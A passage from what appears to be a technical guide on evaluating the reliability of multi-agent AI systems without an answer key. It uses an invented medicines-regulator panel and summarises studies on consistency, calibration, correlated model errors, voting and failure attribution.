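Before each repeat, the regulator should clear the panel's memory and any stored responses, or the panel might return its earlier answer. The regulator should also test with the settings it will use in practice. Setting a model's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero doesn't guarantee identical results, because rounding in the calculations can vary with how busy the server is.

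With three possible recommendations, the simplest measure is the share of pairs of runs that match. Five runs make ten pairs. If four runs return "suspend" and one returns "strengthen the warnings", six of the ten pairs match, or 60%. If three return "suspend" and the other two differ from it and from each other, only three pairs match, or 30%.

A program that always recommended "no action" would pass the first four tests, so the regulator also needs to change decisive details and include files on which the panel first proposes suspension.

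Related answers can conflict in less obvious ways. *LGMT* (2026) describes asking a model about logically equivalent statements. If the model accepts one and rejects the other, one of its answers is wrong, even if the evaluator doesn't know which. The regulator could ask the panel for the probability that the drug caused a patient's liver failure and the probability that it caused that patient any liver damage. If the first is higher, the panel has contradicted itself.

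Assessors still have to approve each change before the test because details that seem irrelevant can matter. For example, a manufacturer's name matters if that company recently had a contaminated factory. Agreeing on what should happen after a change is usually easier than agreeing on the right recommendation, but it still takes expert judgment.

### Separating a real effect from ordinary variation

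Suppose the panel proposes suspension, the regulator rewords the file, and the panel then recommends stronger warnings instead. The rewording may not have caused the change. If the panel proposes suspension on half its runs, two runs on an unchanged file will disagree about suspension half the time.

The regulator therefore needs to run both versions repeatedly. *JevOut* (2026) did this after finding that extra, natural-sounding context could make a decision model called Jev switch from a right answer to a wrong one. It took 100 of the 312 cases where this had happened and ran each version ten more times. In 94 of the 100, the switch recurred and the original version got the right answer at least eight times out of ten. If the panel proposed suspension on all five runs of the original file but on only one of five after rewording, the regulator would have good reason to blame the wording,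 whereas a drop from three out of five to two out of five would be very weak evidence.

### The twelve metrics of Rabanser and colleagues

The most thorough attempt to measure agents this way is the study by Rabanser and colleagues, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They took four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- **Consistency:** whether the agent behaves the same way under the same conditions.
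- **Robustness:** whether its performance holds up when conditions change.
- **Predictability:** whether its stated confidence shows when it is likely to fail.
- **Safety:** how often it breaks rules, and how much harm results.

Some of their metrics work without an answer key, and others don't:

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures | Works without an answer key? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Variation in success across runs | Yes, if applied to the decisions themselves |
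| | Mix of actions | Differences in how often the agent uses each type of action | Yes |
| | Order of actions | Differences in the sequence | Yes |
| | Resources | Variation in cost, time and calls | Yes, if it covers all runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by normal accuracy | No |
| | Environment | Accuracy when data formats change, divided by normal accuracy | No |
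| | Prompt | Accuracy after rewording, divided by normal accuracy | No |
| Predictability | Calibration | The gap between confidence and success rate | No |
| | Discrimination | Whether successes get higher confidence than failures | No |
| | Brier score | The squared error of the stated confidence | No |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks with no broken rule | Yes, for rules that don't depend on the right answer |
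| | Harm | The severity of the violations | Yes, for the same rules, given a severity scale |

Outcome consistency starts from p, the share of runs on which the agent succeeds at a task. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives

outcome consistency = 1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)²

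An agent that succeeds in four of five runs of a task scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36, on that task. Five successes and five failures each score 1. The agent's overall score is the average across tasks. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every run would still average 0.2 with five runs per task, because some sets of five runs split four to one or five to none by chance.

The formula gives the same result if successes and failures are swapped, so the regulator can let p be the share of runs on which the panel's answer is "suspend", without knowing whether suspension is right. Comparing the answers directly can also reveal variation that the scored version misses. For example, an agent that gives five different wrong answers to a question is scored as perfectly consistent because it fails every time.

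One of the two action metrics compares the mix of actions across runs, and the other compares their order. Suppose a reviewer agent searches a database, reads a table and writes its opinion, but on the next run reads the table before searching. The two runs score 1 for mix because they use the same actions. They score 1 − 2/3, or 0.33, for order because turning one three-step sequence into the other takes two edits. Whether this difference matters depends on the task, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest leaving these metrics out where a variety of approaches is useful.

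They measure variation in cost only among successful runs. Without an answer key, the regulator can't tell which runs succeeded and would have to include them all, even those that cost little only because they crashed early.

The three robustness metrics can't be calculated without an answer key because they are ratios of accuracy. The regulator can instead count how many recommendations change, which may also catch changes that the ratios miss. In *ComponentBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers, GPT-5 mini passed 52.5% of 278 tasks in each of two runs, but the result changed on 17.3% of the tasks. As many went from pass to fail as from fail to pass, so the ratio of the two accuracies would be 1, a perfect score.

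### How 15 models performed

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and tau-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require searching the web, doing calculations and reading files. For tau-bench, they used 26 airline tasks that remained after an audit of the answer key.

Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also had GPT-4o write five rewordings of each task, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users. They gave each tool call a 20% chance of a simulated fault such as a timeout, and they changed date formats and field names. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

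Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily, but the overall reliability score improved only slightly. Gains were moderate on tau-bench and close to zero on GAIA. Agents chose similar types of action from run to run but varied the order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can find more ways to approach a task.

Most agents coped well with broken tools and changed formats, but many did worse when somebody reworded the request. On GAIA, accuracy after rewording ranged from 66% to 100% of normal accuracy, according to the results page of Princeton University's *Benchmark*. This is a good reason for the regulator to test several wordings, even if the panel handles software faults well.

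The overall score is an average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately so that good scores elsewhere can't hide a rare but serious violation. It is easy to mistake the average for the probability that an agent will work without failure. On the Princeton page, one agent that answered 79% of GAIA questions correctly scored 0.84 for reliability, while another that answered 26% correctly scored 0.82.

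The usual engineering definition of reliability needs an agreed meaning of failure and a known mix of tasks, which general-purpose agents lack. The medicines regulator has both, so it can use these metrics to find weaknesses and still judge the panel by its failure rate. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends keeping the metrics separate and setting a minimum for each before the runs.

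Rabanser and colleagues also discuss the objection that there is no need to measure reliability separately because capable enough models will be reliable anyway. They agree that a perfectly accurate agent would be perfectly consistent, but point out that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, so their accuracy doesn't show how predictably they fail.

Newer agents may be more consistent than those tested earlier. In one of two setups in *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 computer tasks five times each. It passed 40 tasks on all five runs, four tasks on four runs, one task on one run, and five tasks on none. Its outcome consistency was therefore about 0.94, while the highest score on the GAIA page is 0.84. The tasks differ, so this comparison doesn't show how much consistency has improved. An agent in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) was less consistent,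 passing 24 tasks at least once in repeated runs but only 12 of them every time.

### Calibration and the Brier score

To measure calibration, Rabanser and colleagues group tasks by the agent's stated confidence. They compare each group's average confidence with the share of its tasks the agent got right, then average the gaps across groups, giving larger groups more weight.

An agent can be well calibrated and still give no useful warning. Suppose two agents each get seven of ten tasks right:

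| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the 7 correct tasks | 70% | 95% |
| Confidence on the 3 incorrect tasks | 70% | 30% |
| Average calibration gap | 0 | 0.125 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.21 | 0.03 |

Agent A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which tasks to check. Agent B's confidence figures are slightly off, but they are higher for every success than for any failure, so staff could catch all the errors by reviewing the three low-confidence tasks. The discrimination metric measures this separation as the share of success–failure pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success.

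The Brier score takes both properties into account:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Agent A's score is 0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)², or 0.21. An agent gets its best expected score by stating the probability it assigns to success. Rabanser and colleagues subtract the score from 1 so that higher is better.

Recent models were better calibrated than older ones, but on the GAIA benchmark they were no better at distinguishing their successes from their failures. A user would therefore know more accurately how often such an agent fails overall, but not which answers to distrust.

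All three predictability metrics require knowing whether each answer was right. For contested signals, the regulator could instead ask the panel how likely a randomly chosen assessor is to accept the recommendation. It could then ask one assessor per signal whether they accept it, and calculate a Brier score from the replies. This takes assessors' time but doesn't require them to agree with one another.

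### When a model has to be right every time

Repeating and rewording questions is also useful when an answer key exists. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 136 groups of four closely related questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They asked 18 models each question six times.

The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when a model had to answer all four questions in a group correctly on each of four runs.

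The researchers estimated this from six runs per question. If a model was right in c of them, the chance that four runs drawn at random were all right is C(c, 4) / C(6, 4), where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four runs from c. Five correct runs give 5/15, or one in three. The group's score is the product of the results for its four questions.

Small differences between systems on a single try can become large when every try has to be right. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by about 7 points on the single-try score and by 29 on the every-try score.

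Errors also tend to cluster. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time. If its errors had been independent, it would have passed about 70% of the groups (0.978^16), but it passed 92% because it kept failing the same few questions. Across all models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six runs. An evaluator who repeated those questions without an answer key might have noticed nothing wrong.

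The benchmark includes only questions that at least one model failed during development, so the 86% isn't an estimate of how models perform in everyday use. People answered the original question in each group correctly 91% of the time, but nobody tested whether they could be right 16 times in a row.

In about 8% of the wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question, or accepted a false premise, and missed what had changed. A panel could make the same mistake with a well-known drug by relying on its reputation and overlooking new evidence in the file. After removing questions that people found hard, Kelly and colleagues discarded 115 of the remaining 251 groups for problems such as ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers, or variants that changed the task. The regulator should expect to discard some of its own variants too.

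### What disagreement proves

Comparing two graders can also reveal errors without an answer key, because when a question has one correct answer, two graders who disagree can't both be right. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* uses this reasoning, the same reasoning that set a limit on the accuracy of the regulator's two assessors.

Suppose two graders disagree on 20 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and each case has a correct answer. They have made at least 20 errors between them, so at least one grader must be wrong on at least 10% of the cases. The 20 errors might be split evenly, or one grader might have made them all.

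Sometimes the totals alone are enough to show that a judge model makes errors. If one judge passes 92 of 100 summaries and another passes 70 of the same 100, they must disagree on at least 22, so at least one of them is wrong on 11 or more.

*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses this logic to monitor judge models. The user sets a minimum accuracy, and a program checks whether any possible answer key would allow all the judges to meet it. If none would, at least one judge falls short and the alarm goes off. For example, two judges that are each at least 95% accurate can disagree on no more than 10% of cases, so a 20% disagreement would set off the alarm. The alarm doesn't identify which judge is at fault, but it never goes off when all the judges meet the standard.

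An alarm that stays silent means much less than one that goes off, because two judges that agree on every case might both be right every time or wrong every time. They could easily share a mistake. In one of Kelly and colleagues' groups, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question.

This reasoning also depends on each case having a correct answer, and logic can't establish that one exists. The regulator can therefore use the 10% minimum for questions such as whether a summary quotes the death rate correctly, but not for its contested signals.

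### Consistent but wrong

A system can pass all these tests and still be wrong, which is their main weakness. If the panel reads micrograms as milligrams in every file, it will do so on all five runs, whatever the wording or page order. On the Princeton page, an agent that answered 13% of GAIA questions correctly had the same outcome consistency, 0.84, as one that answered 79% correctly.

High consistency can be an error when a model is meant to behave like people. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) tests models that stand in for survey respondents. People gave the same answer to a repeated personality question about 73% of the time, while one model did so 99% of the time.

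Inconsistency, however, is strong evidence against a claim of reliability. Suppose the regulator runs the panel five times on each of 400 signals, and on 80 of them one run gives a different recommendation from the other four. If each of those 80 signals has only one acceptable answer, at least one of the five runs on each signal must be wrong. The panel has then failed in at least 80 of 2,000 runs, or 4%, which is above the 3% limit in its claim. The regulator can reject the claim without knowing the right answer for any of the signals.

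Some of the 80 may be contested, with both recommendations acceptable, and the regulator shouldn't count those as wrong. But a company whose medicine the panel proposed to suspend could fairly object that another run on the same file would have kept it on sale. The safety committee can deal with this by adding to the acceptance rule a separate limit on how often the panel may change its recommendation when the file hasn't changed.

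## Measuring a multi-agent system as a whole

If the medicines panel changes its recommendation on an unchanged file, something inside it is unreliable. The final answers don't show whether the fault lies in a reviewer, in the aggregator or in what they pass to each other. To find out, the regulator has to test the parts and the links between them as well as the whole. (The regulator, its panel and their figures remain invented.)

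### How errors travel

Suppose the regulator adds an intake agent that summarises hospital reports before the three reviewers read them. One report describes 12 deaths among 1,000 patients, but the intake agent writes "12 deaths among 10,000 patients". The summary still looks plausible. One reviewer might check the original report and use the right figure, which masks the error. Another might repeat the wrong figure. The third might conclude from it that the drug is safer than its competitors, which adds a new error. Two of the three would then recommend no action, and the vote would give the wrong answer even though the aggregator had counted correctly.

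In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) describe these routes and add another, in which a workflow rule ends a case that should have continued. They also point out that extra copies of the last agent can't mask an error that every copy receives from the same earlier step. For example, ten more reviewers who read only the summary would all see 10,000 patients.

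Agents can also fail to share information the team needs. *Grounded Deliberations Help Multi-Robot Teams Collaborate on High-Stakes Tasks* (Teymoorianfard, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of three simulated robots that had to decide whether a task was safe. In one kitchen case, one robot knew that fruit with black dots was spoiled, but only another could see the tomato. In a living-room task, teams running GPT-5.6 luna were right 55% of the time, while always refusing to act would have scored 50%. When every robot received all the images and facts, the teams were right every time, so the model could reason correctly when it had the information.

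The researchers then traced where the incorrect runs went wrong. In the kitchen, the most common fault was that a robot never shared information the team needed (62% of incorrect runs). In the living room, the most common fault was that the team ignored information a robot had shared (35%). Two stronger models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, were almost perfect on the household tasks but still struggled in a hospital with six rooms to search.

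Fixing one step can expose a failure at the next. When the robots had to follow a fixed procedure for sharing information, the rate of unshared information in the hospital fell from 89% to 34% for the other models, but the rate of ignored information rose from 28% to 55%.

### Right answers from wrong records

Agents often keep a shared record that they reuse in later cases. A correct answer doesn't show that the record is correct, because the record may contain errors that didn't affect that answer.

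In *Right Answers, Wrong States*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested multi-agent systems by planting false facts in medical and disaster-response cases. They divided the information among several agents and gave one of them misleading evidence. Across 21 combinations of model and setting, the agents answered the question correctly 64.7% of the time but identified the misleading source only 14.3% of the time. Their shared records scored 43.1% for keeping true facts and leaving out false ones.

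The researchers then took 100 medical cases in which the answer was right but false information remained in the record, and asked for a broader plan for diagnosis and treatment. In 43% of cases, the plan was inconsistent with one based on the correct record. Some of those plans might have differed anyway, since a model can write two different plans from the same facts. The planted errors also make these cases harder than ordinary ones. Still, the study shows why a benchmark with one question per case can miss a damaged record.

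The panel could make the same kind of mistake. It might rightly propose suspending a diabetes drug because of liver failures, but store the wrong dose. That error would begin to matter if the regulator reopened the signal six months later to ask whether a lower dose would be safe.

### What to log and test at each link

| Link | What to log | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Source documents to intake agent | Which documents the agent opened, and whether the software cut any short | Remove a document and check whether the agent reports the gap |
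| Intake agent to reviewers | The exact summary each reviewer received | Plant a wrong figure and count how often reviewers correct, repeat or change it |
| Reviewers to aggregator | Each opinion as the reviewer sent it and as the aggregator received it | Withhold one opinion, or send one twice |
| Aggregator to safety committee | The rule it applied and its recommendation | Supply invented opinions for which the rule gives a known result |
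| Panel to its own memory | Every fact it stores | Compare those facts with the file, even when the recommendation was right |

The aggregator is the easiest part to test. Even when assessors disagree about whether to suspend a medicine, there is no dispute about whether two of the three opinions were for suspension. The regulator can also test the aggregator on as many invented sets of opinions as it needs, instead of waiting for real suspensions, which happen only ten times a year.

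A test that uses planted errors should record which errors each reviewer missed, as well as how many. If every reviewer misses the same 20% of the planted errors, a second and third reviewer add no protection.

It could also use a stricter score from Teymoorianfard and colleagues, who count a run as "solved" only if the team reached the right decision and found and correctly used all the information it needed. A panel that reached the right answer by luck would fail this test.

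### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose each reviewer fails on 10% of signals, the failures are independent, and the aggregator takes a majority vote. The vote fails if exactly two reviewers fail or if all three do:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%

This calculation is cautious because it counts every double failure as a failure of the panel. With three possible recommendations, two reviewers could make different mistakes and leave no majority. The result would then depend on how the aggregator handles a three-way split.

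The aggregator can also fail by itself, for instance by dropping an opinion or misreading "do not suspend" as "suspend". If it fails with probability v, then

panel failure = v + (1 − v) × vote failure

If v is 5%, the panel fails on 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.028, or about 7.7%, of signals. The regulator can't bring that rate below 5% by adding reviewers.

Shared failures have a similar effect. Suppose half of each reviewer's failures have a common cause, such as a shared model, prompt or summary, so all three fail together on 5% of signals. On the other 95%, each reviewer fails independently with probability 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%, which keeps its total failure rate at 10%. The vote then fails on about 0.8% of those signals. With a perfect aggregator, the panel's failure rate is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008, or about 5.8%.

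| Share of each reviewer's failures that is common to all three | Perfect aggregator | Aggregator that fails on 5% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8% | 7.7% |
| Half | 5.8% | 10.5% |
| All | 10.0% | 14.5% |

A single reviewer with no aggregator would fail 10% of the time, which is slightly better than a three-reviewer panel with half its failures shared and an aggregator that fails 5% of the time. With half the failures shared and a perfect aggregator, going from three reviewers to nine would lower the failure rate only from 5.8% to 5.0%.

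### A trial with chemical hazard labels

Tunctürk and colleagues tried this kind of calculation on a real system. Its agents look up a chemical on the European Chemicals Agency's website and return the official hazard statements, such as "highly flammable". The researchers tested the last agent, which reads images of the page. They built three versions of it on different models and ran each one ten times on saved pages for nine substances. This made 270 calls, but they excluded three because of server errors. An answer counted as correct only if it contained exactly the hazard statements in the agency's record.

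A program then kept each hazard statement that a majority of the models had reported. This method tolerates individual models' mistakes better than voting on whole answers does. If one model leaves out "flammable" and another leaves out "toxic", each statement still gets two votes.

| System | Failures, substances with one statement | Failures, substances with several | Estimated failure probability |
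|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 20 | 0 of 70 | 0.05% to 3.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0 of 18 | 7 of 69 | 8.2% to 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0 of 20 | 30 of 70 | 33.9% to 37.7% |
| Majority vote, calculated from the three models | – | – | 3.6% to 6.2% |
| Majority vote, measured | 0 of 20 | 1 of 70 | 1.2% to 5.0% |

The last column assumes that 80% of substances have several statements. Its ranges come from varying the prior assumptions, which matter a lot in small samples. They don't include the uncertainty from testing so few substances.

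Voting protected well against the weakest model, masking 36 of the 37 individual failures. But it didn't clearly beat GPT-5-mini, which never failed. Over ten future substances, the calculated chance of no failure was 53% to 70% for the vote and 69% to 99.5% for GPT-5-mini alone. The researchers therefore advise comparing a group of agents with the best single agent, not the average one. That seems right, though a designer has to know which agent is best before choosing it.

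The only failed vote was on acetone. A server error had removed Gemini's answer, so the two remaining models had to agree, but one left out a statement. The calculation did not account for this situation. The voting program otherwise worked, but the researchers calculated that if it failed on 5% of cases, the overall failure rate would rise to between 8.3% and 10.8%. That would erase most of voting's advantage over even the middle model, Gemini.

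They caution that they chose the nine substances for convenience and that ten runs on one substance are not ten independent tests, so the effective sample lies somewhere between 9 and 267. When they counted substances instead of runs, the three models failed on zero, one and three of the seven harder ones. The estimates widened to 0.4% to 34% for GPT-5-mini and 5% to 41% for the calculated vote, so the data can't separate them. The hazard statements are also public, so the models may have remembered some from training instead of reading the page.

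The study provides little evidence about common-cause failure. If Gemini and Qwen had failed independently, they would have failed together about three times, but they never did. However, Gemini's failures all came from one of the seven substances, and Qwen's all came from three others. If those substances had been picked at random, there would have been a 4 in 7 chance of no overlap. The study is more useful as an example of the calculation than as evidence about how well voting works.

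### Why agreement is weak evidence

Larger studies do find that models fail together. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference answer for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli converted the average correlation between the models' errors, φ, into a number of effective votes:

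effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of models. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the answer is about 2.2. Three reviewers with the same correlation would have about 1.7 effective votes.

When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent models would have been right 99.99% of the time. The whole panel scored 72.0% and the best single model 71.8%. Part of the correlation between the models' errors may come from the answer key, because Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed. If all nine models chose the same defensible minority reading, that would count as a shared error.

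Unanimity can be much less informative than that. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that three agents gave the same answer to 40% of the questions on MuSiQue, a benchmark whose questions require combining several facts. Only 38% of those unanimous answers matched the answer key. On a contested signal, a unanimous panel could also give the safety committee the false impression that assessors would agree.

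Agents can make the same errors because they share a base model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer more often if they have the same developer, the same architecture or a similar size. More accurate models also had more correlated errors, so upgrading all three reviewers could make their remaining mistakes more alike. Even different models can misread a shared prompt in the same way or repeat the same false fact from a shared source.

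Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often two models both accept a false claim:

false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates on false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If the error rates are 10% and 5%, false agreement is 0.5% when the errors are independent, but 5% when the better model's errors are all shared. The researchers tested 15 models by reading the models' internal activity. With one reading method, pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, it rose slightly. Better accuracy reduced false agreement more than variety did.

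Contradictions can also reveal shared errors without an answer key. If two models both accept a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72", they share an error. In an example from Gorbett and colleagues, two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 such pairs, and in 6 of those 10 they also accept the true one. The test catches those 6 shared errors but misses the other 4, where the models look consistent and correct, so it gives only a minimum for the number of shared errors.

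Correlations between pairs of agents also don't determine how often the vote fails or whether all the agents ever fail together. Suppose each of the three reviewers fails on 10 of 100 signals, and each pair fails together on exactly one. The correlations are the same whether or not that signal is the same for every pair. If it is, all three reviewers fail on it and the vote fails once. If each pair has a different one, the vote fails three times, but at least one reviewer is right on every signal.

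Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that no method of choosing among models' answers can be right when every answer is wrong. All 67 models tested missed the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%, while a calculation from the pairwise correlations had predicted about 2.3%. The regulator should therefore count the signals on which two reviewers fail and those on which all three fail, instead of reporting only an average correlation.

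### Better ways to combine answers

Truth discovery estimates the right answers and each agent's reliability from the agents' answers alone. A typical method takes a vote, gives more weight to the agents that agreed with the majority, and repeats the vote with the new weights. This works if the agents err independently, but if a large group of agents shares a weakness, each round can give that group more weight.

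*Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (Berti-Equille, 2026) compared ways of combining answers from 13 agents built on five base models. The six agents that used Llama 3.2 were the least accurate, scoring between 43% and 49% on 160 exam-style questions. Four used Qwen2.5 and scored between 76% and 83%. A simple majority vote got 62.4% of the questions right. Dawid–Skene, a classical method for estimating reliability from agreement, got only 50.0%. On 98.8% of questions, it chose the Llama group's most common answer, which was right only 47% of the time.

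Berti-Equille's method gives less weight to the votes of related agents. Each agent in a group of six gets a sixth of a vote, so the group counts about as much as one independent agent. When agents were grouped by base model, the method raised accuracy to 71.6%. On a larger set of 10,000 questions, it scored 70.7%, compared with 67.4% for majority voting.

The benefit of discounting depends on whether the largest group of agents is also the most accurate. Berti-Equille repeated the comparison with hundreds of smaller sets of agents. On the exam questions, discounting beat majority voting in 98% of the randomly chosen sets whose largest group wasn't the most accurate, but lost in 84% of those whose largest group was. Neither of the two statistics Berti-Equille tried could distinguish these situations without an answer key.

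On three of the four benchmarks, using 20 labelled questions to choose the best single agent beat every method of combining answers. The agents were fairly small models and the questions were multiple choice, so this may not hold for long safety files. But the regulator has plenty of settled signals, and it could cheaply use some of them to find its best reviewer before paying for three. None of these methods suits the contested signals, because they only work if each question has one true answer.

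Yang and colleagues' method examines the agents' reasoning instead of counting their answers. It splits each agent's reasoning into steps and merges matching steps into a tree. Wherever the tree branches, an auditor model reads the shared steps and the next few steps on each branch, then chooses the better-supported branch. The researchers trained the auditor on examples in which the popular branch was sometimes wrong.

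Tests of the auditor used three agents at a time, four ways of organising the agents, and four benchmarks. Accuracy was about 3.2 percentage points higher than with majority voting. On school maths problems, the auditor recovered the right answer 65% of the time when the majority was wrong but another agent was right, and kept the right answer 97% of the time when the majority was right. The models were small and old, and the gain on those maths problems shrank to less than one percentage point with the strongest of them.

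An auditor also can't recover a correct answer that no agent gave. In two tests of factual questions, no agent had the right answer in 83% and 76% of the cases that majority voting got wrong, so better aggregation could have fixed at most the other 17% and 24%.

For the medicines panel, this approach would suit disagreements about evidence. If two reviewers say nobody tested for viral hepatitis and the third cites a positive test, the aggregator can look for the test in the file. If the reviewers differ on how much risk a patient with no other treatment should accept, the aggregator should report the disagreement to the safety committee instead of choosing a side.

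### Deciding which agent caused a failure

After a failure, the regulator needs to know what to repair. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the "mistake step" as the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the system to fail. Naming the right agent is easier than naming the right step, because one agent may act many times in a case.

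Automated methods often fail to identify the agent responsible for a failure, and they fail even more often to identify the decisive step. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2025 study of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, in which the best method identified the agent in 53.5% of cases and the step in 14.2%. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the same benchmark, Who&When, and reports much lower accuracy for steps than for agents with every method it compares.

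Multi-agent failures are hard to diagnose partly because experts disagree about the cause. Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, asked three experts to mark every step that helped cause a failure in 289 logs. Of the steps that anyone marked, 16.2% were marked by all three experts, 27.8% by two, and 56.1% by only one. For example, one expert might think an agent should have searched the web first, while another would accept starting with code.

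In and colleagues argue that models appeared to do poorly at this task because earlier benchmarks allowed only one cause per failure. When they compared models with the experts' combined markings, the models ranked the steps much better than chance. This is good evidence that a single-cause answer key is too strict. It doesn't show that every marking was defensible, because the researchers deliberately gave the experts little guidance. Some of the disagreement may come from mistakes or different ideas of what "cause" meant.

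Model annotators disagree too. *ReCast* (2026) used three judge models to find the root cause of 1,496 failed runs. All three agreed on 766 runs (51%), and two of the three agreed on another 346 (23%). People had to review the remaining 384.

Published labels can make attribution look more certain than it is. For *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three annotators discussed the uncertain cases until they agreed, so every final label is unanimous, however much they disagreed at first. As with any reference standard, the regulator should keep each annotator's original labels.

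The regulator can also test a suspected cause directly. Suppose the panel misses a suspension on all five runs of a file, and an assessor blames the intake agent's summary. The regulator can correct the summary, change nothing else, and run the panel five more times. If the panel now proposes suspension every time, the summary affected the outcome. Telling reviewers to check the original reports might also prevent the failure. In that case, the regulator can choose between the two repairs without deciding which agent was to blame.

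### Testing the parts and testing the whole

Tests of single agents take few resources and show where a fault is, but they mislead when an agent gets better information in the test than it does at work. In the living-room task, GPT-5.6 luna would have scored 100% if an evaluator had given it all the evidence, while teams that had to share the evidence scored 55%. Separate failure rates also don't show whether the reviewers fail on the same signals, and calculations based on those rates can omit cases such as a missing answer.

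Whole-system tests include all of this, but they can hide weak parts. In the chemical trial, the vote failed once in 90 runs, even though Qwen failed 30 times. If the designers had later replaced GPT-5-mini with a weaker model, Qwen's failures would have started to affect the vote. Whole-system tests also need complete cases, which are scarce for suspensions.

The regulator should therefore use the parts to predict how often the panel will fail, then compare the prediction with its actual failure rate. Tunctürk and colleagues did this, and their calculated range of 3.6% to 6.2% overlapped the measured range of 1.2% to 5.0%. This was a weak check because both ranges came from the same runs, so the regulator should test the prediction on new signals.

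If each reviewer fails on 10% of signals, the reviewers fail independently and the aggregator is perfect, we should expect about 11 failures in 400 signals. If assessors find 23, the reviewers may share about half their failures, or the aggregator may be failing on roughly 3% of signals. Assessors can check the logs to tell which. If at least two reviewers had already failed on most of the 23 signals, the aggregator isn't the main problem, and the regulator should look for a model, prompt or document those reviewers share.

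## What a small number of cases can show

The regulator can tell 11 failures from 23 because the panel handles 400 signals a year. Only about ten of those signals warrant suspension, though, and missing one of them is the worst mistake the panel can make. Suppose that after a year it has missed none. That is good news, but a fairly bad panel could produce the same record by luck. (The regulator, its panel and their figures remain invented.)

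### Ten suspensions without a miss

If θ is now the panel's miss rate, the reliability formula gives it a (1 − θ)^n chance of getting n suspensions right in a row. A panel that misses one suspension in five would still have an 11% chance of a perfect ten. The usual 95% upper limit is the miss rate at which a perfect record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − θ)^n = 0.05, so θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Suspensions without a miss | 95% upper limit on the miss rate | Time needed at 10 a year |
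|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 1 year |
| 30 | 9.5% | 3 years |
| 149 | 2% | 15 years |
| 299 | 1% | 30 years |

From about 30 cases upwards, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives nearly the same limits.

With one miss in ten, the limit is the value of θ at which the panel would have a 5% chance of one miss or none:

(1 − θ)^10 + 10θ(1 − θ)^9 = 0.05

This gives about 39%. The panel would have to get the next seven suspensions right to bring the limit back to 25%. An error in the reference standard can also raise the limit. Suppose a new assessor rereads the settled files and finds an eleventh medicine that everyone, including the panel, should have suspended. The limit then rises from 26% to 36%, although the panel hasn't changed.

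Requiring a perfect record also rejects many good panels. A panel that misses 0.5% of suspensions has a 47% chance of getting through the 149 cases needed for the 2% limit without a miss. If the regulator allows one miss, the test needs 236 cases, or almost 24 years, and the good panel's chance of passing rises to 67%.

### Why more runs are not more cases

The regulator can't order more suspensions, but it can run the panel on the same ten files 30 times each. Even if all 300 runs were correct, the 1% limit for 300 cases wouldn't apply, because a panel that can judge a file correctly will probably do so on every run. The extra runs show how dependable the panel is on those ten files, but provide little evidence about how it will handle new ones.

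Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, separate the two kinds of variation. For n cases with T runs each, the variance of the average score is

σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nT)

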